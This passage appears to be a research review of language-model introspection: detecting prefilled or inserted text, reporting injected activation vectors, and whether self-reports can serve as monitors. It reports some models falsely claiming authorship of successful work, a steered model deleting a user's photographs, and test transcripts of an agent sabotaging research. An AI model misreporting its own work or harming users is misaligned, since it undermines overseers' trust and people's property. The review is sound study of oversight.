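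Injecting the same concept after the reply, while the model read the question about it, had no similar effect. For the model to accept "bread", the concept had to be present before the word, as a real intention would have been. It was not enough for the concept to be active when the model answered.

### A check against an earlier prediction

Lindsey proposes that the model uses attention to check the word against its earlier predictions. At each position in the text, attention compares a vector called a query with a vector called a key from each earlier position. The better the match, the more information the later position takes from the earlier one. Here the query would represent the word that actually appeared, and the key would represent the word the model had been about to say. A good match would lead the model to claim that it intended the word.

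This is the closest known parallel to a comparator in a language model. The model predicts the result before it arrives, keeps the prediction, and later compares the two. It doesn't need a separate forward model to convert a command into an expected sensation, because the intended output and the resulting input are both tokens. A match leads the model to claim the word as its own, much as a match produces a feeling of agency in the comparator account. But nothing cancels the word, which stays in the text for the model to read.

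Lindsey inferred this check from the models' answers and has not identified the parts of the network that carry it out. The injection worked best slightly past the middle layer, but when Lindsey asked models to report injected concepts directly, it worked best about two thirds of the way through the network. The two abilities therefore probably use different mechanisms.

The experiment also doesn't fully separate recalling a stored intention from recomputing it. The injected vector stays in the activations for the sentence, and the model uses those activations again when it answers the question. If it recomputed what it would say, the altered activations would also lead it to bread. Lindsey acknowledges a spectrum between the two, since a model can draw on anything from the raw text to a nearly finished prediction. The pseudonymous blogger kindgracekind similarly objects that the injection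 might change only the model's later report, not how it first registered the word.

### Replacing what the model stored

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied when the comparison happens. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to think of a food and explain why it was interesting. A chat model tends to settle on one topic before it produces the first word of such an answer. After the model answered, they asked it whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer.

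When the answer began with an inserted "Haggis is", the model usually reported that the answer had been prefilled. Asvin G. and Lindsey then replaced the activations stored for the user's request with those from another request, "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". The text stayed the same, but the stored activations now agreed with the answer. Across the five topics they tested, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" had been between 0.56 and 0.99. After the replacement, it fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth.

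The opposite replacement produced false alarms. When the model freely chose a topic, it correctly reported no prefill, but it reported one after the researchers swapped in the activations from a request about something else. This worked for all eight topics they tried, although the best moment for the swap varied.

The swap could change the verdict even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model began to assess it. The model must therefore have made the comparison when it had to report, not when it first processed the inserted words. This partly supports kindgracekind's objection, because a manipulation can change the report without changing how the model first processed the words. The timing also differs from that in the electric fish, whose brain compares prediction and input after every pulse.

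However, the swap replaced everything the model had stored about the request, not just its choice of topic. A model that went back to the request, found a request for a description of haggis, and recomputed its answer would give the same verdicts. The experiment is good evidence that the model compares its answer with something stored earlier, but weaker evidence that the stored item is an intention rather than the question.

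### Surprise at each token

Language models also have a signal that does follow every token, which is how surprising the token was. Surprise is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the token beforehand. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.7 nats, and one with a probability of 0.2 has a surprise of 1.6 nats. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that activations in Llama track this quantity. When they shifted the activations towards higher surprise, the model became less certain of what came next.

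Surprise resembles a prediction error, but it is a single number that measures how unexpected a token was, not what the model expected instead.

Models are also more certain when they read their own writing. Asvin G. and Lindsey had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts and then read their own and one another's answers. The researchers measured each model's uncertainty by the entropy of its predictions, which is the average surprise expected from the next token. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The difference was near zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion. Llama showed almost no difference before chat training.

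Llama did not seem to use this signal when asked about a prefill, though it would be natural for a model to do so. Asvin G. and Lindsey split the effect of their swap into two parts, one along the directions that represent surprise and entropy and one containing everything else. The surprise part left the verdict unchanged, while the rest reproduced the whole effect. So although Llama represented how unexpected the inserted words were, it used other information to answer the question about them. The researchers tested the verdicts only in this model, with simple prompts.

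### Detecting an insertion and resisting it

A model can also depart from inserted text without reporting that someone else wrote it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured the two responses separately in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Because a model might reject harmful text whoever wrote it, they instead collected 1,527 questions about everyday preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in all seven phrasings, which left 652 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

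The researchers inserted text at the start of the answer, at the start of some visible reasoning, or in an earlier turn of the conversation. In the main test, the text argued for the option the model did not prefer. They counted a response as resistance if the model did not end up with the inserted preference. They counted a response as detection if the model then answered "not me" when asked whether all of its earlier text was its own.

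Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 percent of the insertions, depending on which of three places they were in, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. The researchers summarise this as balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on inserted and genuine text. Opus 4.5 scored between about 55 percent (the average of 9 and 100) and 68 percent, while guessing would score 50.

Detection and resistance often came apart. The table gives the share of all trials in which Opus 4.5 did one without the other.

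| Place of the inserted text | Detected it but followed it | Resisted it without detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Start of visible reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

Detection and resistance also depended on different features of the text. When another model rephrased the insertion in its own style, the odds that Opus 4.5 detected it rose almost fivefold, while resistance hardly changed. When the text argued against the model's preference instead of for it, the odds of resistance rose about 32-fold and the odds of detection only 1.7-fold. Part of the effect on resistance follows from the definition, because a model that gives its usual answer counts as resisting only if the inserted text disagrees with that answer.

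The gap widened with moral questions and statements about seeking power. Opus 4.5's resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 49 to 87 percent, but its balanced accuracy fell from 67 to 53 percent, close to chance. When it explicitly objected, it criticised the question or described the inserted text as its own mistake. A model that changes course after an insertion may therefore not have recognised the insertion.

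The wording of the question about authorship also made a large difference. Opus 4.5 did worse when the question didn't mention tampering. When it could reason before answering, its balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning rose to 96 percent. But in nearly all the cases where it detected inserted reasoning, it cited unusual structure, mainly a visible tag marking the text as thinking. For insertions in the answer or an earlier turn, it most often cited an unfamiliar style. These explanations may not describe how it reached its verdict, but they fit the finding that rephrasing made detection easier.

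### Claiming good work and reading hidden tags

Wang and colleagues also tested longer transcripts in which models had fixed software bugs or chatted with users. No model did consistently well. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy was 80 percent on the software tasks and 52 percent on the chats, while GPT-5.2's was 41 and 74 percent.

Some models, notably Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim a software transcript as their own if the work had succeeded. After reading a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini answered, "I remember the whole thinking process," though it had no such memory. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, disowned nearly all the software transcripts, including most of its own successful ones.

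Formatting also affected the answers. The testing software had added tags to GPT-5.2's messages. People could not see these tags in the transcript viewer, but other models received them as text. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tags as evidence that it had not written the messages. Removing the tags shifted its answers by 24 percentage points on the chats and by about 9 points in the other direction on the software tasks. A model can reasonably use a strange tag to spot an insertion, but doing so requires no knowledge of its own intentions.

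In another test, 14 models read the same conversations, in some of which the researchers had replaced one of the assistant's turns. The models rated how likely the turn was to have come from a different source. The probability that a model rated a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one was 0.80 for Opus 4.6, 0.66 for GPT-5.2 and 0.36 for the older GPT-4o mini, where guessing would give 0.5. The conversations came from public collections, so the models had not written the original turns either. The better models were noticing a change of writer, which they could do without recognising their own writing.

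Models also rarely detected the foreign text unless asked to. When the researchers told them simply to continue these conversations, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on it, and they seldom did.

Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the experiments are harder to repeat on them. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash don't support partial prefills, so outside researchers cannot write the start of a model's reply.

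### Disowning what is harmful

Wang and colleagues also inserted transcripts in which an AI agent did something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research. Opus 4.5 denied writing 88 percent of them. The researchers had no comparable transcripts of Opus 4.5's own misconduct, so they could not tell whether it had detected the insertion or would have denied writing any transcript of such behaviour, even its own.

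Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 1,085 harmful requests. For each request, they wrote the start of a compliant answer on the model's behalf, let the model continue, and then asked Lindsey's question, whether the model had meant to say that. Among requests where the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models claimed on average that they had intended 25.3 percent of the answers (an earlier version of the abstract gave 27.3 percent).

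A model that disowned every answer would claim no prefilled ones even if it recognized nothing, so Nguyen and colleagues subtracted the rate at which each model claimed prefilled answers from the rate at which it claimed normal ones. The largest difference was 74 percentage points, in Qwen3-14B, which claimed about 87 percent of its normal answers and 13 percent of the prefilled ones. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters showed little difference or claimed the prefilled answers more often.

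Much of this apparent recognition came from the models' training to refuse harmful requests. Earlier research had found a direction in a model's activations that largely controls refusal. When Nguyen and colleagues removed this direction from six models, the difference fell to nearly zero in all of them. Removing a random direction also reduced the difference in several models, and by about as much in Qwen3-14B, so some of the drop may come from general damage to the model.

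The researchers got clearer evidence by inserting harmless text of the same length that had nothing to do with the request. The Qwen models claimed to have written this text about as often as they claimed their own answers, so they had been reacting to the harmful content, not to the insertion itself. Google's Gemma models still told harmless insertions apart from their own answers, at least as well as they did harmful ones. Two models can therefore give the same correct answer to Lindsey's question for different reasons.

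Three of the Qwen models almost always answered no to "Did anyone tamper with your response?", whether or not someone had. Nguyen and colleagues then trained models to answer the question about intention correctly. This increased the difference in every model with 8 to 32 billion parameters, but it did not improve answers to the question about tampering. The training also made most of the models more likely to go along with a harmful prefill.

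### Recognising one's own writing

In other experiments, researchers show a model a text in a new conversation and ask whether the model wrote it. The activations from the original writing are gone, so the model cannot consult stored intentions and has to recompute them or judge by style. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test collection that includes this task, calls it "amnesic" attribution because it depends on regularities in the text rather than recall.

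Results conflict on whether language models can recognize their own text. In Lindsey's summary of earlier research, Panickssery and colleagues found that models had some ability to distinguish their own text from that of people and other models, and could become very good at it with training. Laine and colleagues found that only some models did clearly better than chance. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes work by Ackerman and Panickssery in which a small chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, succeeded on several such tasks, while the version without chat training did poorly. They also found a vector they could add to the model's activations to make it claim to have written almost any text, or subtract to make it deny having done so.

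Asvin G. and Lindsey report that Ackerman and Panickssery found that the probability the model gave a text was a poor guide to whether it claimed authorship. The model must have relied mostly on something else, possibly style, even though a likelihood ratio would be the obvious way for it to recognise its own text without a memory of writing it.

*Know Thyself?* (2025) reports failure on a larger scale. When asked whether they had written a text, most models scored below 90 percent, the score they would get by always answering "no" if ten models had each written a tenth of the texts. Most of the models rarely answered "yes", so they missed nearly all of their own texts. When asked which of ten models had written a text, they did little better than guessing.

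Davidson and colleagues, whose work Lindsey also summarises, found no consistent self-recognition either. The models they tested chose the answer they judged best, regardless of who had written it. This would look like self-recognition whenever a model judged its own answer best.

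## Language models that report changes made to their activations

Inserted words leave clues in the text, such as a strange tag or an unfamiliar style, and a model can use these to identify the insertion without using its earlier activations. Concept injection leaves no such clues because it doesn't change the text. Some models can still report the change to their activations on a fraction of trials, but researchers disagree about what the models are detecting.

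### The injected-thought experiment

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations and would do so on some trials. He then asked, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what it was about. He made vectors for individual words as in the prefill experiment, and added them to the activations from just before the question until the end of the model's answer.

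In one example, Lindsey injected a vector made from text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported noticing an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported detecting a thought before it mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The order matters because an injected vector tends to make a model talk about the concept anyway, and a model that had already done so could infer the injection from its own answer.

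Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength of the many Lindsey tried. An injection chosen without that search would probably go unnoticed more often. When Lindsey injected nothing, the released Claude models made no false claims of an injection in 100 trials.

Random vectors worked less well. Opus 4.1 detected none until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the usual strength, and then it detected 9 out of 100. Sign-reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals at strength 4, although the words the model output in those trials followed no visible pattern. The model can therefore detect some disturbances without meaningfully describing their content.

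The model also had to be told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 percent, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had detected the injected concept.

### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey calls a model's report about its internal state introspective if it meets four criteria:

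1. Accuracy: the report is correct.
2. Grounding: the report depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a language model because it learned to do so in training is accurate, but its report is not grounded.
3. Internality: the influence of the state on the report does not pass through the model's own output. A model that notices it has been writing strange answers has only read its transcript.
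4. Metacognitive representation: the model registers something about the state before it reports it. A model pushed towards the word "love" might answer "I am thinking about love" only because "love" was the likeliest word to end the sentence.

The experiment tests accuracy and grounding directly, because the researcher knows whether the vector is present and changes nothing else. The rule that the model must report detecting the concept before naming it supports internality. The evidence for the fourth criterion is indirect, because Lindsey did not find the representation itself. A vector for bread should make the word "bread" more likely, but it has no obvious connection with "yes", so a correct "yes" seems to require an extra step in which the model registers that something is out of place. *Introspection or entropy*, a forum post about a replication in open models, accepts the evidence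 for accuracy and grounding in limited cases.

### A bias towards "yes"

A model needs no extra step to report an injected thought if the injection simply makes it say "yes" to everything. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found this in the small open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B. Injections shifted the model towards "yes" over "no" both when they asked about an injected thought and when they asked questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" This general shift accounted for the whole effect.

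Lindsey had checked for a general bias toward "yes" in Claude by injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Larger open models fall in between. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. The models showed little bias on plain factual questions but more on questions that resembled the original one. At one setting, Qwen3 said in 29 percent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3 percent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

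At many layers, Qwen3 was also as likely to answer "yes" when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore relied on the other layers, where questions about the model's own injection produced more "yes" answers than any of the control questions. Some detection therefore remains after allowing for the bias toward "yes", though less than the raw rates suggest.

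### A circuit that says "no" by default

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B reaches its answer about whether its activations were changed. They used a separately trained approximation that splits each layer's computation into many small units called features. Each feature responds to a particular pattern in the activations and pushes later layers in a particular direction.

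Two groups of features mattered. Gate features, in the later layers, promote the answer "no" and are most active when there is no injection. They hold back an answer, unlike the cricket's gate, which blocks a sense. Evidence carriers, in the layers just after the injection, each respond more strongly as the disturbance grows along their own preferred direction. Together they suppress the gate features, and when they suppress them enough, the model stops saying "no".

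A toy version with invented numbers shows why the circuit needs two stages. Let *x* be the size of a disturbance along one axis, positive one way and negative the other. One carrier responds with max(0, *x*) and another with max(0, −*x*). If each unit of carrier activity takes 2 off a gate whose resting activity is 10, the gate's activity is

*G* = max(0, 10 − 2|*x*|)

The gate's activity is 10 without a disturbance and 2 after a disturbance of 4 in either direction. A single carrier would miss half of these disturbances. Macar and colleagues found the same pattern in real gates, whose activity was highest with no injection and fell as the injection grew stronger in either direction.

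When the researchers reset the leading gate features to their activity without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they gave those features their injected activity in runs without an injection, the model claimed to detect a thought in up to 25.1 percent of trials. Removing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate, but removing only the top-ranked carriers, out of hundreds of thousands, had little effect on detection.

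In this account, no part of the model computes the expected activations and subtracts them from the actual ones, as a comparator would. Some carriers are specific to a subject, and those for granite include features for geological terms, which presumably also respond to ordinary text about rocks. Such a circuit might therefore confuse an injection with an unusual prompt.

The circuit is also selective. Gemma detected the vector for "trees" in 97 percent of trials and the one for "monuments" in none. Macar and colleagues checked whether the detectable vectors merely point in a direction that favours "yes". For 23.3 percent of the pairs of detectable concepts they tested, the model detected both the difference between the two vectors and its opposite, which a single "yes" direction could not explain.

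### What training adds

Gemma's base model, the version before chat training, reported detecting a thought in about 40 percent of trials whether or not there was one. To find out when the ability appears, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published versions from each stage of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In the next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), it is trained on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Macar and colleagues also ran their own short versions of DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model. The table shows the detection rate minus the false positive rate, in percentage points.

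| Training | Detection minus false positives |
|---|---|
| Developers' supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Developers' DPO, after the fine-tuning | +9.8 |
| Short DPO run | +14.4 |
| Preferred answers only, without the rejected ones | −13.5 |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 |

A negative number means that the model claimed injections more often when there were none than when there were some. The contrast between good and bad answers evidently matters, because imitating the good answers alone did not help. The subject of the answers mattered little, since every type of training data produced some of the effect. Much of the improvement came from a drop in false claims, to about zero after DPO.

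Training also seems to hide part of the ability, because chat models learn to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that controls refusal from Gemma's activations, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false positives rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. They then trained a single bias vector and added it to the activations at one layer in every run. On 100 concepts not used in training, it raised detection by 74.7 percentage points with no false positives.

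Training a model on the detection task can improve its performance further. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that detected 1.2 percent of injections before training and learned to detect them reliably, even when the vector was present at only a single token. Macar and colleagues report that Rivera and Africa reached 95.5 percent on new concepts in 2026, with no false positives, but that the training weakened the model's refusals. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, adds that the skill carried over only to concepts with vectors close to those used in training. A model trained this way could therefore miss disturbances unlike those in its training.

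Models that deny an injection can still show signs of it in their activations. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) studied a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters that almost always denied that a concept had been injected. The logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last, revealed clear signs of detection that faded in the final layers. Giving the model an accurate explanation of how introspection in AI might work raised its detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 percent and its false positive rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

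### Finding the place

Asking a model where a change occurred, rather than whether one occurred, avoids a bias towards answering "yes". In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the activations for one of them, and asked the model which sentence's activations they had changed. They also trained a probe to identify that sentence from the activations at the point where the model answers.

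Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3 percent of the time and the model 11.1 percent, which is chance level. By the end of base training, the model reached 89.6 percent. In Rubin and colleagues' test, the model had to name a sentence and could not answer "none", so it never had to decide whether anything had happened. Preference training may mainly affect that decision, which would reconcile this result with the finding that detection appears only after preference training.

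Rubin and colleagues also found that the information was easy to extract. Before training, when the model's weights were random, a probe identified the altered sentence 37.2 percent of the time. The trained model's success depended heavily on where they added the vector, falling to 37.7 percent when they moved it from the first layer to the seventh. To locate the altered sentence, the model therefore only needs to pick up a trace that almost any network of this design would carry forward, so its success does not show that it can inspect its computation in general.

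Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) combined the two questions in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They showed models ten labelled words and either injected a concept at one of them or changed nothing. The model had to answer with a label or "none", and only its first token counted, so it could not infer anything from its own answer. The table gives the mean over six ways of labelling the words. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 percent of the time.

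| Model | Correct position, concept injected | False alarms, nothing injected | Correct position, random vector injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 10.6% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 37.2% | 6.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 12.2% | 0.0% |

(Zou and colleagues tested the random vectors with only one of the six labellings.)

The models clearly located many of the injections, but the results cover only the 300 concepts that each model located best in a preliminary test, which Zou and colleagues selected by searching its vocabulary. These models also raised false alarms, which the Claude models did not. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama named a position in 26 of 30 trials with no injection.

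A language model has many attention heads, each of which gathers its own selection of information from earlier positions. Zou and colleagues found 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers of each model, between 3 and 4 percent of all its heads, that affected whether the model reported a position. Restoring these heads to their normal output made the model answer "none" more often despite an injection. One or two "router heads" in a later layer affected which position the model named. In another test, the researchers gave the gate heads their outputs from an injection at one word and the router heads their outputs from an injection at a different word. The models named the router heads' word in 38 to 40 percent of trials and the gate heads' word in only 3 to 5 percent.

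Like Gemma's circuit, this one has separate parts for deciding whether to report a change and for filling in the details. But Macar and colleagues found that removing whole attention layers barely affected detection. The difference may come from the tasks. Zou and colleagues altered a single word, so attention has to carry any trace of the change to the position where the model answers. In Lindsey's design, which Macar and colleagues followed, the vector is already present at that position.

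### Injection or just an odd prompt

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that the injected-thought experiment contains only normal and injected trials. "My activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true on the same trials, so a model could score well by noticing only that something is unusual. They added a third kind of trial without any injection, in which the prompt began by saying that the model was obsessed with a concept and had to keep bringing it up.

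With only two answers available, several models often called these trials injections. Gemma 3 27B did so in 48.5 percent of them, although it reported only 10.9 percent of real injections and none in normal trials. The model had no better option for an unusual prompt, so this result alone is not decisive. Singh and colleagues therefore also let models choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and a normal trial. These are the answers of Llama-3.1-70B with one of their two wordings:

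| What happened | Model said "normal" | Model said "injection" | Model said "manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After a real injection, the model was almost as likely to report a manipulated prompt as an injection. Of the answers that reported some kind of intervention, 52 percent named an injection when there had been one, compared with 38 percent when the prompt had been manipulated. This difference is small enough to be of little use to a monitor, and the results varied widely between concepts. The model also usually failed to recognise a manipulated prompt, although it could easily have done so by reading the prompt.

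Singh and colleagues do not conclude that models cannot introspect, and they could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used. They also set a stricter standard than Lindsey's, under which a model must represent its own state as a state. In their example, a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size would detect many injections without such a representation. Even a model that passed their three-way test would not have met this standard.

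### The reply

Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection. By Lindsey's criteria, noticing an internal change counts as introspection if the report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the change into words. The dispute is partly about definitions, because Singh and colleagues want evidence of a separate process that monitors the model's states, which Lindsey's criteria do not require.

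Zou and colleagues also present two experiments as evidence that their models do not detect every kind of anomaly. In one, they replaced a word in the list with the concept word itself and injected nothing. The models named the replaced position at most 11 percent of the time. An odd word therefore does not have the same effect as an injection in their task, but it is a much milder intervention than a long passage about an obsession.

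In the other experiment, Zou and colleagues injected random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors (last column of their table above). The models reported a position no more often than when nothing was injected, so the size of a disturbance cannot be enough for models to report it. However, the comparison favours the concept vectors, because they had been selected for success and the layer and strength had been chosen to suit them, while the random vectors had not been selected.

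Other models do detect random vectors, so detection depends on the model and the task. Opus 4.1 detected 9 in 100. Rubin and colleagues' model located 89.6 percent of the vectors in a test that used equal numbers of concept vectors and random ones. Even if it located every concept vector, it must have located at least 79 percent of the random ones.

### Noticing without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald take a different route to a compatible conclusion, that models can detect that something happened without being able to identify it. Qwen3's detection rate reached 53.9 percent at the best layer, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent of trials at any layer. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8 percent were "apple". The wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant things, whereas partial access to the content should have made them resemble the injected concepts.

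When Lederman and Mahowald stopped injecting the vector at the end of the prompt, Qwen3 still detected the injection about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. Correct guesses also came later in the answer than wrong ones. With one injection layer, wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words and correct ones after about 43. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the model first detects a disturbance and then, if the vector keeps pushing it towards a concept, eventually says the word.

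Lindsey had also considered the naming unsurprising, because injecting a concept's vector makes a model talk about that concept anyway. The correct name in a successful trial is therefore weak evidence that the model read the content of the "thought". The detector can still be selective, as it was in Gemma. It may respond to only some vectors without passing on which one triggered it.

### Noticing a change and identifying its source

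An animal can tell from a prediction error that something was unexpected, but not whether an outside event or a faulty forward model caused it. Language models seem to have a similar limitation with their activations, and they may not even compute the right kind of error.

Suppose a model could predict its activations from the text alone. Write *h* for the actual activations and *F*(text) for the prediction. Without an injection, *h* equals *F*(text) however strange the text is, because the text is what caused the activations. A prompt about an obsession would leave no residual. With an injection, the residual at the altered layer would be

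*h* − *F*(text) = *αv*

which is the injected vector itself. This comparison would separate the trials that Singh and colleagues' models confused, and it would also give the content that Lederman and Mahowald's models could not report. The models' errors suggest that they compare their activations with what is usual, and not with what this particular text should have produced. A monitor outside the model can come closer to the second comparison.

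Naming the affected position does not identify the source either. A robot's residuals can show which part of its arm met an unexpected force without showing whether a person pushed it or a motor failed. Similarly, a model that correctly answers "word 6" has found where the activations are unusual. It answers "injection" because that is the only cause given in the question.

### States that models do not report

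Some injected states change a model's behavior without appearing in its reports. Ferrara used a "pain" vector that earlier researchers had extracted by comparing descriptions of pain with descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. The name refers to those descriptions and does not imply that the model feels anything. He added the vector while models answered neutral questions, then asked them what had changed. As a control, the models also read the same answers with the vector removed, to show how much they could infer from the altered wording alone.

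Qwen2.5-32B did not name the injected pain in any of 2,880 trials. In the smaller models, reports made with the vector present were rarely more accurate than reports based on the text alone. The information was still present at the point of reporting, where a probe distinguished pain from sadness with 98 to 100 percent balanced accuracy. With a small trained addition, the smaller models could also report the state correctly on every new task.

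The state also affected the model's choices. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 percent of trials with the pain vector and 16 to 29 percent with a sadness vector. A model's statement that nothing has changed is therefore poor evidence. Ferrara tested only three open-weight models, of at most about 32 billion parameters, but for them a simple probe monitored the state far better than asking the model did.

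### What a clean record in 100 trials allows

Self-reports also have a problem when an alteration is rare. No false positives in 100 trials sounds close to perfect, but if the true false positive rate is *f*, the chance of seeing none in 100 independent trials is

(1 − *f*)¹⁰⁰

If the true false-positive rate were 1 percent, 100 trials would still produce no false positives 37 percent of the time. At a rate of 3 percent, this would happen about 5 percent of the time, so by the usual 95 percent standard, the Claude result rules out only rates above about 3 percent. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. Lederman and Mahowald also saw no false positives, but in 30 trials with Qwen3 and 50 with Llama, so the rate could be as high as about 10 percent for Qwen3 and 6 percent for Llama. Ferrara applies the same reasoning to the reports themselves. A model that names the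 injected state in none of 120 trials could still name it up to 2.5 percent of the time.

Suppose an operator asks the model about an injection in each of a million runs, and someone has altered one run in 10,000. If the model detects 20 percent of the 100 altered runs, it gives 20 true alarms. At a false positive rate of 3 percent, the 999,900 normal runs give about 30,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,500 is real. The actual rate may be far lower than 3 percent, but 100 trials are too few to show that.

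The table repeats the calculation for other detectors. The second row uses the detection rate that Rivera and Africa reached with training, and the third uses the rates for Gemma 3 27B after Macar and colleagues removed its refusal direction.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 20 | 29,997 | 1 in 1,500 |
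| 95.5% | 3% | about 96 | 29,997 | 1 in 315 |
| 63.8% | 7.3% | about 64 | 72,993 | 1 in 1,145 |
| 20% | 0.002% | 20 | 20 | 1 in 2 |

Reducing false alarms helps much more than improving detection. Asking twice and requiring two "yes" answers would help if the answers were independent. At a 3 percent false alarm rate, false alarms would fall to about 900, though true alarms would also fall from 20 to 4. But both answers would depend on the same activations, so whatever caused the first false alarm would often cause the second.

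At a detection rate of 20 percent, half of the alarms would be real only if the false positive rate were about 0.002 percent, or one in 50,000. Confirming that rate with the same confidence would take about 150,000 normal runs without a false alarm. Those runs would have to include strange prompts as well as ordinary ones, because Gemma 3 27B made no false claims on Singh and colleagues' normal trials but classified nearly half of their manipulated prompts as injections.

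## Predicting a model's behaviour and activations in order to spot surprises

Asking a model about its own state works only if the model both notices a change and reports it. A monitor could instead predict the model's behaviour or activations and look for departures from the prediction. It would need a predictor to serve as the forward model. The model itself is one candidate, because it might have information about its own behaviour that an observer could not get by watching it.

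### A model as its own predictor

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested this with hypothetical questions. For example, they asked a model for the second character of the response it would give if asked for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji. A model that would have said "Togo" should answer "o". The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers compared each prediction with the model's actual response when given the list directly.

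Untrained models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on kinds of task that were not in the training. The two models had learned from equivalent evidence, so if the first did better, it presumably had information that the examples did not contain.

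| Model to predict | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

The advantage held in both directions, so a difference in capability between the models does not explain it. More examples did not remove it either, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples. In GPT-3.5, an older model, the advantage was only 0.8 percentage points.

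Self-training also made the models' predicted probabilities more accurate. A model that would name a cat 60 percent of the time, a bear 30 percent and a bat 10 percent should give "a" a 70 percent chance of being the second letter. On a task like this, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 points to 8.7. GPT-4o, after training on Llama's behaviour, had a gap of 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answers, so Llama could not have copied the probabilities from them.

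Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates itself, with some layers computing the answer it would give and later layers extracting its second letter. This fits the failures they found, some of which were on questions about long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story the model would write.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) found a similar advantage in newer models that had no special training. The paper compares short-term self-prediction to the forward models of motor control. The models had to predict a particular word of their own answer, forecast which side they would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it, identify which of several similar questions had produced an answer, and guess a secret word from clues they had written. On average, the models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (*p* = 0.021). The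 secret-word task contributed little to this comparison because every model guessed more than 90 percent of the words.

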